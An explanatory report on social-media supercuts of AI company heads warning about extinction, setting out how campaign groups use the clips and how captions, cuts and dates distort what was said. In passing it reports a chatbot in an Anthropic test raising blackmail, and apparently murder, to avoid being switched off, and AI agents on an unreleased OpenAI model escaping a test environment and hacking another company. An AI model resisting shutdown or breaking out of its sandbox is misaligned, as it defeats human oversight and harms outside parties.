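# Video compilations of AI company leaders acknowledging extinction risk

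## What the compilations are, who makes them and how to test them

Campaigners for tighter control of artificial intelligence often quote the people who build it to make their case. They take clips from interviews, conference talks and legislative hearings in which the heads of AI companies speak of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and post them on social media, either singly or as a supercut, a video that joins many short clips on one theme. Much of the clips' force comes from the speaker's position, because a chief executive who warns that his own product could kill everyone seems to be speaking against his own interest. Some listeners, however, take the same warning as advertising.

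The best-known extracts come from four men. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, once OpenAI's head of research, co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs one of its competitors, xAI, as well as Tesla and SpaceX.

Some of the executives' remarks are more than ten years old, but the subject reached a much larger public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives in a post on X that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ten days later, Wright's *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* (2026) called predictions of an AI apocalypse a meme and revisited the executives'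 early statements.

### The campaigns and their demands

ControlAI, a British non-profit founded and led by Andrea Miotti, wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. On the page about its American work, it declines to support policies that leave the extinction risk untouched, such as moratoriums on AI data centres. In its *Campaign Statement* for Canada, it asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to enforce the ban. Its staff spend much of their effort briefing legislators. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) reports briefings to 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

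PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement with groups in more than 15 countries, separate from PauseAI US. It publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually backed by a binding international treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes write that they would exchange the pause for a better instrument, and that a movement needs a single clear demand. An earlier and more detailed proposal from PauseAI (2024) would have paused models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It counted a model as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training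 runs.

The two groups therefore need slightly different things from a clip. Da Rui and Fournes write mostly about catastrophe, so an executive who fears a catastrophe helps their case whether or not he means that everyone dies. ControlAI's case is about extinction, so it needs executives to use that word. It introduces this case with the phrase "even the CEOs" on its campaign page, on the page about its American work, in its impact report and in the script of an animated film it helped to make. A PauseAI flyer makes the same appeal, citing the chief executives of every major AI company, but acknowledges that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, disagrees.

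### What the compilations contain

The best-documented compilation is *You Have No Idea How Terrified AI Scientists Actually Are*, a film of 15 minutes 46 seconds that was online by August 2025 on Species, a YouTube channel run by Drew Spartz. A public document, *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, lists the film's quotations, apparently in running order. The sources include social media posts by both PauseAI and ControlAI. They also include newspaper articles, survey results and academic papers as well as recorded speech, so the film is probably a narrated essay that contains a supercut. The document has no captions or view counts, and its timestamp brackets are empty, so it doesn't show how long each extract lasts.

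The list opens with the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio, followed by several company heads. Later entries cover how soon superintelligence might arrive, estimates of p(doom) (an informal name for someone's probability that AI ends in disaster), biological weapons and drones. The last entry is an opinion poll in which 82% of respondents wanted to slow AI down. Of the four executives, only Hassabis has no entry of his own.

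| Speaker | Year on the list | Words or substance | What the list cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2023 | "between 10 and 25 percent" | Press article on p(doom) |
| Amodei | 2023 | Action "has to happen fast" | Senate hearing, with timestamp |
| Amodei | 2023 | "basically no ability to stop it" | Podcast interview page |
| Altman | 2015 | "the end of the world" | Future of Life Institute web page |
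| Altman | 2023 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Washington Post profile |
| Altman | 2023 | "lights-out for all of us" | Fortune collection of quotations |
| Musk | 2018 | "far more dangerous than nukes" | Conference recording, with timestamp |
| Musk | 2023 | 20–30% chance of "existential catastrophe" | Future of Life Institute post on X |
| Altman | 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Altman's own essay |
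| Amodei | 2023 | AI could enable large-scale biological attacks | Senate hearing, with timestamp |
| Altman | 2023 | AI that could design new pathogens | Fox News article |

Only three of the eleven entries cite a specific moment in a recording. Most of the rest rely on someone else's report, and two give percentages for Amodei and Musk that come from third-person descriptions rather than their own words. The film may well show the original footage where the list cites an article, but a viewer who wanted to check the Altman lines would start from secondhand news reports.

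ControlAI keeps a more careful, text-based collection on a quotations page that gives each speaker's job title, the wording, a month and year, and a link to a source. It has eight entries for Altman, eight for Musk, five for Amodei and three for Hassabis, running from October 2014 to February 2026. The word "extinction" occurs twice in those 24 entries, both times in quotations of the 2023 statement, a single sentence that Altman and Hassabis signed but did not write. In their own words, the four men talk of annihilation, the end of the world, lights out, or things going catastrophically wrong. Only some of these phrases plainly mean that everyone dies.

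ControlAI's campaign page places portraits of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei near an "AI Risk Warning Video", and its social media feed consists largely of single clips, each with a written caption above it. Fifteen of the clips that ControlAI (2025) posted between 27 October and 11 November 2025 feature Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and several others, but none of the four executives. Two of the fifteen show Connor Leahy, whom the captions introduce as head of the AI company Conjecture and who also directs ControlAI's American work. ControlAI evidently relies on the four executives more in its standing argument than in its daily posts.

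### Audiences and paid creators

ControlAI reaches far more people through paid collaborations with established creators than through its own YouTube channel. Its own videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. Miotti counted fourteen such collaborations between December 2024 and January 2026, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers combined. The subscriber total is only the potential audience, since most subscribers to a channel will not watch any given video.

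Other groups pay for similar work. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the same risks, has funded 30 media projects, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their work covered AI's effects on society.

These figures are a poor measure of how many people have seen an executive talk about extinction, because many of the sponsored videos are not supercuts. The film that Frost and Miotti wrote for the animation channel Rational Animations is a scripted explainer. It follows AI capability as it rises from 2019 to what the script calls "incomprehensible machine gods", and the company heads appear only as signatories of the 2023 statement. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told reporters that he leaned towards thinking it "silly"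 to expect AI to kill us. Other commissioned videos don't cover extinction and are about how fast AI is improving.

A video's packaging can matter more than its content. Spartz told the Berkeley fellows about his video on an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first. He then kept the footage but replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail further down in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

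### The same format applied to jobs

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont used the supercut in 2026 to make a different argument, that AI will destroy American jobs. His video, which The American Bazaar reported from X, sets Musk, Suleyman, Amodei, Altman and Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, beside Sanders's warning. The caption attributes to Musk the claim that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and to Suleyman the claim that most white-collar work will be automated within 12 to 18 months. It ends with a call for Congress to act. Sanders also appeared in a separate video about the threat of superhuman AI, and ControlAI has circulated a clip of him comparing AI to a meteor, although ControlAI will not support the kind of pause on new data centres that he favours.

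Two of the extracts show how the format can change a sentence's meaning. Altman's is about selling intelligence as a utility, "like electricity or water". On its own it describes a business model, but between two predictions of mass unemployment it reads as another threat. The American Bazaar quotes Karp as telling the World Economic Forum that AI "will destroy humanity's jobs". He almost certainly said "humanities jobs", because he continues with the example of someone who studied philosophy at an elite school. The misspelling, which may have been accidental, turns a forecast about arts graduates into one about everyone.

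### Four questions for each clip

One test is whether the quotation is complete. The Species list quotes the passage from Amodei's podcast interview that ends with "basically no ability to stop it", and marks two cuts with bracketed dots. In a video, the same cuts would show at most as a jump in the picture, and a cutaway shot would hide that. The only way to find missing words is to check the recording, a transcript or a report from the time. A campaign page is poor evidence of what the speaker said, though it is good evidence of how people use the quotation.

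The second thing to check is whether a clip includes the question that prompted the remark, because the question can supply most of the meaning. ControlAI's page quotes Altman, in October 2025, saying only "Yes", which would be useless without the bracketed note that someone had asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence. The page also includes a March 2025 exchange in which Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk about killer robots "annihilating humanity" and Musk replied with percentages. A clip that starts with Musk's answer leaves out Cruz's phrase, and a caption that adds it back may attribute to Musk a sentence he never spoke.

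Captions need checking separately, especially where the speaker said "catastrophe" and the caption uses "extinction". Extinction means that every human dies, while a catastrophe is very large harm to civilisation that may include extinction or fall well short of it. Two statements reported in the same Axios article show the difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, wrote that AI "could kill all humans". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die". The outcome Christiano described would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction because some people would survive.

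Journalists blur extinction and catastrophe as readily as campaigners do. The Axios article begins with researchers calculating the risk of human extinction and in the next sentence gives the odds they assign to "AI catastrophe". Amodei's range of 10 to 25% has also been presented sometimes as the chance of catastrophe and sometimes as the chance of extinction. ControlAI's quotations page keeps his qualification that he meant something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls the range the chance of a catastrophic outcome. But the Species source list reproduces a page from a group called Secure Future AI that defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists his range under that definition.

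A caption can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Above a clip of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, ControlAI wrote that he expects superintelligence could arrive in less than a decade, and then that "experts warn it could lead to human extinction". A careful reader will see that the second claim is not Pachocki's, but someone scrolling past may well remember him as having predicted human extinction.

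The fourth question is whether the viewer learns when the speaker made the statement, and whether the speaker still believes it. The Species list dates Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity to 2023, apparently the year of the newspaper profile that repeated it. ControlAI dates the same line to February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Speakers also become more or less worried over time. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) recorded a "notably more optimistic tone" from Altman, who by then had told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Three months later, he gave his one-word answer to the question about mankind's existence. By September 2026, he and Amodei were among the industry leaders calling for a general slowdown, according to *AI leaders clash over safety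 fears* (Martindale, 2026).

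## Sam Altman: from "the end of the world" to "lights out"

The Species source list and ControlAI's quotations page both include the same two spoken remarks by Altman. In 2015 he seemed to predict the end of the world, and in 2023 he said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". The 2023 remark is much better supported than the 2015 one, which circulates in several versions and may have been a joke.

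### The 2015 remark and its versions

Altman made the earlier remark while he was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups. Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice-president of engineering, interviewed him on stage at the company's Open Air conference in June 2015, and Business Insider covered the event the same day. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) quoted Altman's comment on the growing AI market: "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world ..."

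Longer versions of the quote are now more common. ControlAI's version begins with "I think" and has a longer ending. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* has the same ending and adds the hedge "sort of". The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 review of how AI companies talk about extreme risks also includes "sort of", but omits the part of the quote about companies.

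| Version | Date given | How AI leads to the end of the world | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberger | June 2015 | "probably most likely" | "there'll be great companies" |
| ControlAI | July 2015 | "probably, most likely" | "great companies created with serious machine learning" |
| Tom's Guide | 2015 | "probably, most likely, sort of" | Same as ControlAI's, quoted separately |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | "probably, most likely, sort of" | Missing |

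The filmed clip probably comes from the Airbnb interview. The hedges come in the same order, "in the meantime" is in the same place, and a reporter typing in the audience could have caused the small differences. July may just be the month when someone uploaded the video. But neither ControlAI nor Tom's Guide names the event, and Altman could have used the line twice. If he did, the rest of the Airbnb interview is still evidence of what he thought that summer, but it isn't the context of the clip.

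Cutting the second half removes the comic shift from a prediction of doom to a cheerful remark about business, and it hides the topic. Weinberger reports no question from Curtis, only that the subject was the AI market, so the great companies may have been Altman's actual answer and the end of the world an aside. The full sentence is still hardly more reassuring, since an investor is expecting disaster and looking forward to the companies that come first. ControlAI keeps both halves, as did TechRadar when it ran the line as a quote of the day in June 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*).

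### Whether Altman meant it

Tom's Guide argues that the viral quotation is misleading because Altman was speaking informally, years before ChatGPT, and people usually share the sentence without its ending. It says the remark "wasn't a forecast" and that Altman was only acknowledging that powerful technologies bring large benefits and serious responsibility. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, had earlier described the line as "at least partially in jest", but added that Altman often expressed real worry.

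Tom's Guide's complaint about the missing half of the quotation is fair. The rest of its case is weaker because it relies largely on comparisons with old scares about the internet, television and calculators, which might help show that Altman was wrong but not what he meant. Tom's Guide also shortens the quotation in its own headline, leaving out "most likely, sort of" and the part about great companies.

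Altman's writing from that year is better evidence. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces his two essays on why people should fear superhuman machine intelligence and how governments should regulate it. He called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but "unlikely to destroy every human in the universe". He argued that a machine might wipe out humans without malice because it needed their resources for some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing the bacteria ill.

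Altman wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive such a machine. He thought the machine could also solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that this was "not the default case". His proposals included a new government agency, regular demonstrations of companies' capabilities to regulators, and a rule requiring self-improving software to get human approval at each step. He thanked "especially Dario" Amodei for reading drafts.

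In the Airbnb interview, Altman said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Galef (2015) said in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* that Altman "didn't pull any punches", and noted that the sum was four orders of magnitude larger than the institute's own grant programme.

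Altman was therefore probably joking in his delivery and serious about the danger. It is also fair to caption "the end of the world" as extinction, since he had written about the destruction of every human. The bare clip misleads mainly about the odds. In the essays, Altman ranked machine intelligence as the greatest threat but gave no probability. He didn't expect the good outcome by default, but he never wrote that extinction was the most likely one. "Probably most likely" is a stronger claim, and it is the part of the sentence that depends most on tone of voice. A supercut that uses the clip should at least keep the second half of the sentence and show the year.

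### "Lights out for all of us"

The second line comes from a January 2023 conversation with Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. hello-ai-forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* identifies the recording as the second of two parts. In the lightly edited *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, an audience member asks Altman for his best and worst cases and what he would and would not like to see. Jackson's *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot ChatGPT* mistakenly attributes the question to Loizos, but this does not affect the meaning.

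Altman began with the best case and spent longer on it than on the worst. He imagined AI systems discovering more in a year than humanity had in seventy thousand, probes exploring the whole universe, and "unbelievable abundance". He said this case was so good that describing it made you "sound like a really crazy person". The bad case, "and I think this is important to say", was "lights out for all of us". He immediately added that in the short term he worried more about "an accidental misuse case", and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety work and that he wanted to see much more of it.

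The clip passes most of the tests. "All of us" plainly means everyone, so a caption can say extinction. Altman said, unprompted, that the point was important, so it is hard to dismiss as a slip or a joke. But he was asked for a worst case, and his answer doesn't estimate how likely that case is. ControlAI's version includes the words "the bad case", which show that he is describing a worst case, but a clip that starts at "lights out" would omit them.

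Most press reports included more of Altman's answer than the clips do. Fortune (2023) and Jackson gave the best case, and Shin printed the sentence about misuse directly after "lights out". The exception is PC Gamer's headline, *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'*, which presents misuse as the cause of the bad case. In the transcript, Altman calls accidental misuse "super bad" and describes it as a nearer-term risk, but he doesn't say it would kill everyone.

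More seriously, the clip omits Altman's next point, which was that work on AI's capabilities and work on its safety shouldn't be treated as opposites. He thought they were "almost the same thing" and that progress on capabilities had also made the systems safer. Asked later about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of work, he said the safest world was one where the transition began soon and then went slowly. Campaigners use his warning to argue for a halt, but he gave it while defending his company's decision to carry on. The omission lets a viewer assume that he agreed with the campaigners, even though the clip doesn't misquote him.

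Altman used more measured language in writing. In a blog post the following month, also on ControlAI's page, he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human intentions, "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do the same. Grievous harm does not necessarily mean extinction, but the Future of Life Institute notes that in the same post he committed OpenAI to proceeding as if the risks were existential.

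### The senator who thought it was about jobs

One misreading of Altman made him sound less worried than he was. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee chair, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own greatest long-term fear.

Neither of the 2015 essays mentions jobs, but Altman answered about employment and did not correct the senator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then said that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, and Shin included the line in her collection.

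A clip that ended after Altman's first reply would be genuine, but it would make a sentence about human extinction seem to be about unemployment. Even his second reply was much vaguer than the essays. The hearing is therefore poor evidence that he had abandoned his earlier view, especially since he signed the 2023 statement two weeks later (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

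### A calmer tone and a one-word answer

Over the next two years Altman put less emphasis on extinction. At Stanford, an interviewer asked him whether the biggest danger from AGI would be a cataclysmic event or something "more subtle and pernicious". According to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he was concerned about the subtle dangers because people are more likely to overlook them, and he wondered whether society could adapt quickly enough. This is a judgement about which risks people neglect, so he could still think the cataclysmic risks are very large.

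His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, was more optimistic. He wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society is resilient. The Future of Life Institute quoted this beside his earlier "lights out for all of us" remark and concluded that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings".

Yet he gave his one-word "Yes" on the greatest threat to mankind's existence only four months later, in October 2025. The interview was most likely the first episode of MD MEETS, a podcast presented by Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer. The episode appeared around the end of that month, and its description lists superintelligence among the subjects but doesn't mention this exchange.

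ControlAI's entry ends at Altman's "Yes", and anything he said next could matter a good deal. In another conversation that month, recorded on 17 October, he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The two answers are compatible, since the greatest threat to human existence need not be the most likely or the nearest. The "Yes" is good evidence that Altman still ranked the threat first ten years after his essay, but it does not support a caption saying that he expects extinction.

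### Altman's view in 2026

The clearest evidence of how likely Altman thinks extinction is comes from Capitol Hill on 30 July 2026, when a reporter asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. In TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he calls the odds "very low" and declines to give a number or a range. He said that anyone who could give an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future. Altman was in Washington to discuss AI policy with lawmakers and officials, which gave him a reason to sound reassuring. Even so, his answer differs greatly from his earlier remark that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world.

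By September he sounded graver. That summer, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman warned that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Coxon resigned from Anthropic days later, and public alarm followed. On 11 September, Altman spoke for an hour with Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune.

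He told her that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh) reported that he also acknowledged that AI could escape human control. He said of the Hugging Face incident and later ones like it, "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen," but he resisted calling them a total loss of control. He thought OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on monitoring its models and keeping them aligned with human values.

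A future supercut could easily misuse one part of the interview. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman flatly rejected a 10% risk of "AI killing us all by the end of the decade". The figure echoes estimates by Anthropic researchers that had been in the news all week, and nothing in the reports suggests that Altman adopted it. A caption reading "Altman on the 10% risk of extinction" would suggest that he had. Fortune's accounts also differ on what he rejected. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes it as a 10% risk of "a catastrophic AI outcome", which is broader than extinction. Neither journalist quotes Altman's sentence directly, so his wording should be checked against the video of the interview.

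Within days Altman posted on X that AI progress could go "very badly" in two ways (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Humans might lose control of AI, or one person, company or country might use it to gain enormous power and impose a worldview on everyone else. He called the second outcome "extremely dystopian", but people would survive it. In 2015 he had also worried about humans misusing machine intelligence, though his examples then were attacks on financial markets and air traffic control.

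"Lights out for all of us" still represents Altman's view if the clip presents it as a worst case. He has not withdrawn it, and he now talks about loss of control as a practical problem for his company. His written line about the greatest threat to humanity also still represented his view as of October 2025. However seriously he meant his 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely" end the world, he now calls the chance of extinction very low, so an undated clip of that remark misrepresents what he believes today.

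## Dario Amodei and Elon Musk: what the percentages refer to

Altman has refused to give a probability of extinction, but Amodei and Musk have both given percentages. A percentage fits easily into a caption and sounds more considered than "lights out", but it means little unless the viewer knows which outcome the speaker meant. Musk's figures refer to annihilation, while Amodei's refer to something broader and vaguer, which people who repeat them often interpret in their own way.

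### What Amodei counts as a bad outcome

Amodei had described a range of bad outcomes years before he gave the percentages. In July 2017 he was a research scientist at OpenAI, on a two-person safety team with Paul Christiano. ControlAI quotes him as saying that month that the fear "at the extreme end" was that artificial general intelligence "could destroy humanity". He associated this fear with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and said he could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen.

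Earlier in the transcript of Robert Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Wiblin asked what the potential dangers were and why anyone should worry about them. Amodei began with ordinary failures. He said that self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade, which still wasn't good enough, and that a general intelligence would have to cope with far more varied situations. He imagined one managing the stock market or the economy badly and doing damage that took a long time to undo. He described "a long tail of things of varying degrees of badness", with the destruction of humanity at the far end.

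Amodei then qualified the remark that ControlAI quotes, saying the worst could happen if the system was powerful enough and people had handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with researchers who thought this likely or the default outcome, but wanted people to take it seriously "at the very least as a tail risk". He also worried that a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state might deliberately misuse even a safe system. About two minutes later, when Wiblin asked whether the risks were overblown, Amodei said the most probable result was perhaps that things would turn out "totally fine". He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

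ControlAI's wording matches Wiblin's transcript apart from one obvious transcription slip, and "destroy humanity" justifies a caption about extinction. But Amodei was describing a possibility, and a caption that presented it as a forecast would contradict the rest of his answer. ControlAI also lists the quotation under his present job title, although he said it in 2017, before Anthropic existed.

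In the same year he told a conference that he was also afraid of not building AI. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* quotes him as "very worried about whether civilization will actually survive" another century or two without it. Someone who saw only the extinction clip might assume he thought stopping was the safe choice.

### The 2023 range

ControlAI's next estimate from Amodei is from October 2023, when he put the chance "that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. It probably comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a podcast episode of almost two hours released on 6 October. The episode has a three-minute chapter near the end called "Probability of AI Catastrophe" and a 35-second chapter nearly 40 minutes earlier called "Will AI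 destroy humanity?" The estimate is most likely from the later chapter, but anyone using the clip should check the exact question against the recording.

The conversation then turned to misuse for about four minutes and ended with Amodei's "optimistic outlook". ControlAI also quotes him in July 2023 as worrying that within two or three years AI models could do "very dangerous things with science, engineering, biology". At that point a jailbreak, a trick that gets a chatbot past its safeguards, "could be life or death". An attacker with an engineered disease could do terrible damage to civilisation without any AI escaping control, and without killing everyone. Axios likewise uses "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people using AI as a weapon and systems escaping human control.

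ControlAI's quotation is fair even though it omits the question, because it keeps "might be" and the phrase about civilisation. The Species list gives only the range, so the caption writer has to decide what the number measures.

### The 25% chance of things going "really, really badly"

Amodei gave the later figure on 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, interviewed him on stage at the company's AI summit in Washington and asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He said there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

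Axios described VandeHei's question in two ways. Its article explained p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". In a post on X, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, Axios wrote that VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar added a third description, "society-ending".

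| Where the figure appears | Figure | Outcome it is attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei in 2023, as quoted by ControlAI | 10–25% | "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| Amodei at the Axios summit, 2025 | 25% | "really, really badly" |
| Axios article on the summit | 25% | AI "destroys humanity" |
| Axios post on X | 25% | AI "ends in disaster" |
| TechRadar | 25% | "society-ending disaster" |

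A caption should use Amodei's words, because "doom" has no agreed meaning, as Axios's two descriptions show, and he objected to the term before answering in different words. There is still a case for the stronger caption, since VandeHei asked about doom and Amodei answered with a number, which a listener could reasonably take as his chance of doom.

Both Axios's post and ControlAI's quotation leave out the 75%. Viewers can calculate that figure, but they can't tell from it that Amodei expects the other outcomes to be very good. He described those outcomes in June 2026 in Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), comparing the progress ahead to all the improvements in health and living standards since 1900. He also called himself "increasingly optimistic" that people would get through the dangers.

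His two figures for 2025 also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an outcome in between, so he was probably giving rough odds on two extremes. Axios noted a year later that inside an AI lab a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, though almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. TechRadar compared Amodei's estimate to a one-in-four chance of a car exploding every time the driver turned the key, but the car is a much worse bet because the driver takes that risk repeatedly.

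Amodei's 2025 figure is the top of the range he gave in 2023, so a supercut that played the two statements in order might suggest an increase in worry that the numbers don't support. According to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he reaffirmed 10 to 25% in June 2026, so the estimate is still current. The summary describes this as the probability of "civilizational collapse", though that phrase may be the summariser's own, and adds that he thinks Anthropic's work lowers the probability more than it raises it. Editors could confuse this estimate with a similar number from a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), in which Amodei gave a 20 or 25% chance that AI models would stop improving.

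### From catastrophe to extinction

To turn Amodei's estimate into an extinction risk, one needs a second number, the share of catastrophes that would kill everyone:

extinction risk = chance of catastrophe × share of catastrophes that kill everyone

None of his quoted estimates includes that share. The shares in this example are purely illustrative.

| Chance of catastrophe | If one catastrophe in five kills everyone | If four in five do |
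|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% |

If extinction accounts for a fifth of a 25% chance of catastrophe, the extinction risk is 5%. If it accounts for four-fifths, the risk is 20%. Across Amodei's whole range, the extinction risk runs from 2% to 20%. A caption that gives him a "25% chance of extinction" would be right only if every catastrophe he has in mind left no survivors, which is hard to reconcile with his including misuse. Campaigners could still make a strong case that 2% is far too high, but Amodei hasn't given that number.

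The same arithmetic affects comparisons between Amodei's figure and Altman's "very low" odds of extinction, which TMZ reported. If one catastrophe in fifty killed everyone, Amodei's 25% chance of catastrophe would mean a 0.5% risk of extinction, so he and Altman may disagree less than they appear to in the clips.

### "Closer to real danger"

ControlAI's most recent quotation from Amodei, from January 2026, has no percentage. In it, he wrote that we are "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". The date and subject suggest that it comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on AI risk from that month. In the essay, Amodei considers systems that are more skilled than the most capable humans, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the 38-page essay as a warning of "civilization-level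 damage" unless people intervene quickly and wisely.

The sentence compares two years without giving a level of risk for either. "Closer" may also refer mainly to time, since a danger can come nearer without becoming more likely. That would explain how Amodei could write this in January and repeat his 2023 range in June. The quotation needs little context beyond its date if it is presented as a warning that the danger is approaching. It doesn't support a caption about extinction, because "real danger" is no more specific than "really, really badly".

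### Amodei's complaint about three-second clips

Amodei has criticised how his warnings are clipped, although he was talking about jobs. When Chang asked whether he still thought AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he answered that the original clips "always get cut out of context to three seconds". He said he had been giving an order of magnitude for how disruptive AI could be, that he always discussed possible remedies too, and that his message was "definitely not 'doom is coming'".

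Bloomberg's editing may have changed the context of that line. In the shorter film, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Amodei gives the same denial almost word for word after a different question, about critics who call his warnings "doom marketing". His answer about the 50% figure starts at "I don't know exactly, but I'm still pretty concerned", without the complaint about clips. He may have said the line twice, but the editors more likely moved it. The denial makes sense in either place, so a viewer of the film alone would have no reason to suspect a cut.

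His complaint applies well to the September 2025 clip, which lasts only a few seconds and omits the good outcome, but less well to ControlAI's 2023 quotation, which keeps his main qualification.

### Altman on the industry's warnings

Altman objected to such warnings as a competitor of Amodei's. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amodei made a rare post on X in mid-August 2026 defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and to communicating risk. A week later, the podcaster David Senra released an interview in which Altman said the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits. *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (Washington Examiner, 2026) covered the interview the same day.

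According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), Altman complained that AI builders had spent years discussing extinction and job losses without explaining how to reduce the harms. He parodied the industry's message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". He named no one, but SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took Amodei to be the target. Altman told Senra that he also worried about AI escaping human control, but he objected that people frightened by that prospect might trade away "a lot of liberty for safety" and leave a few companies in charge.

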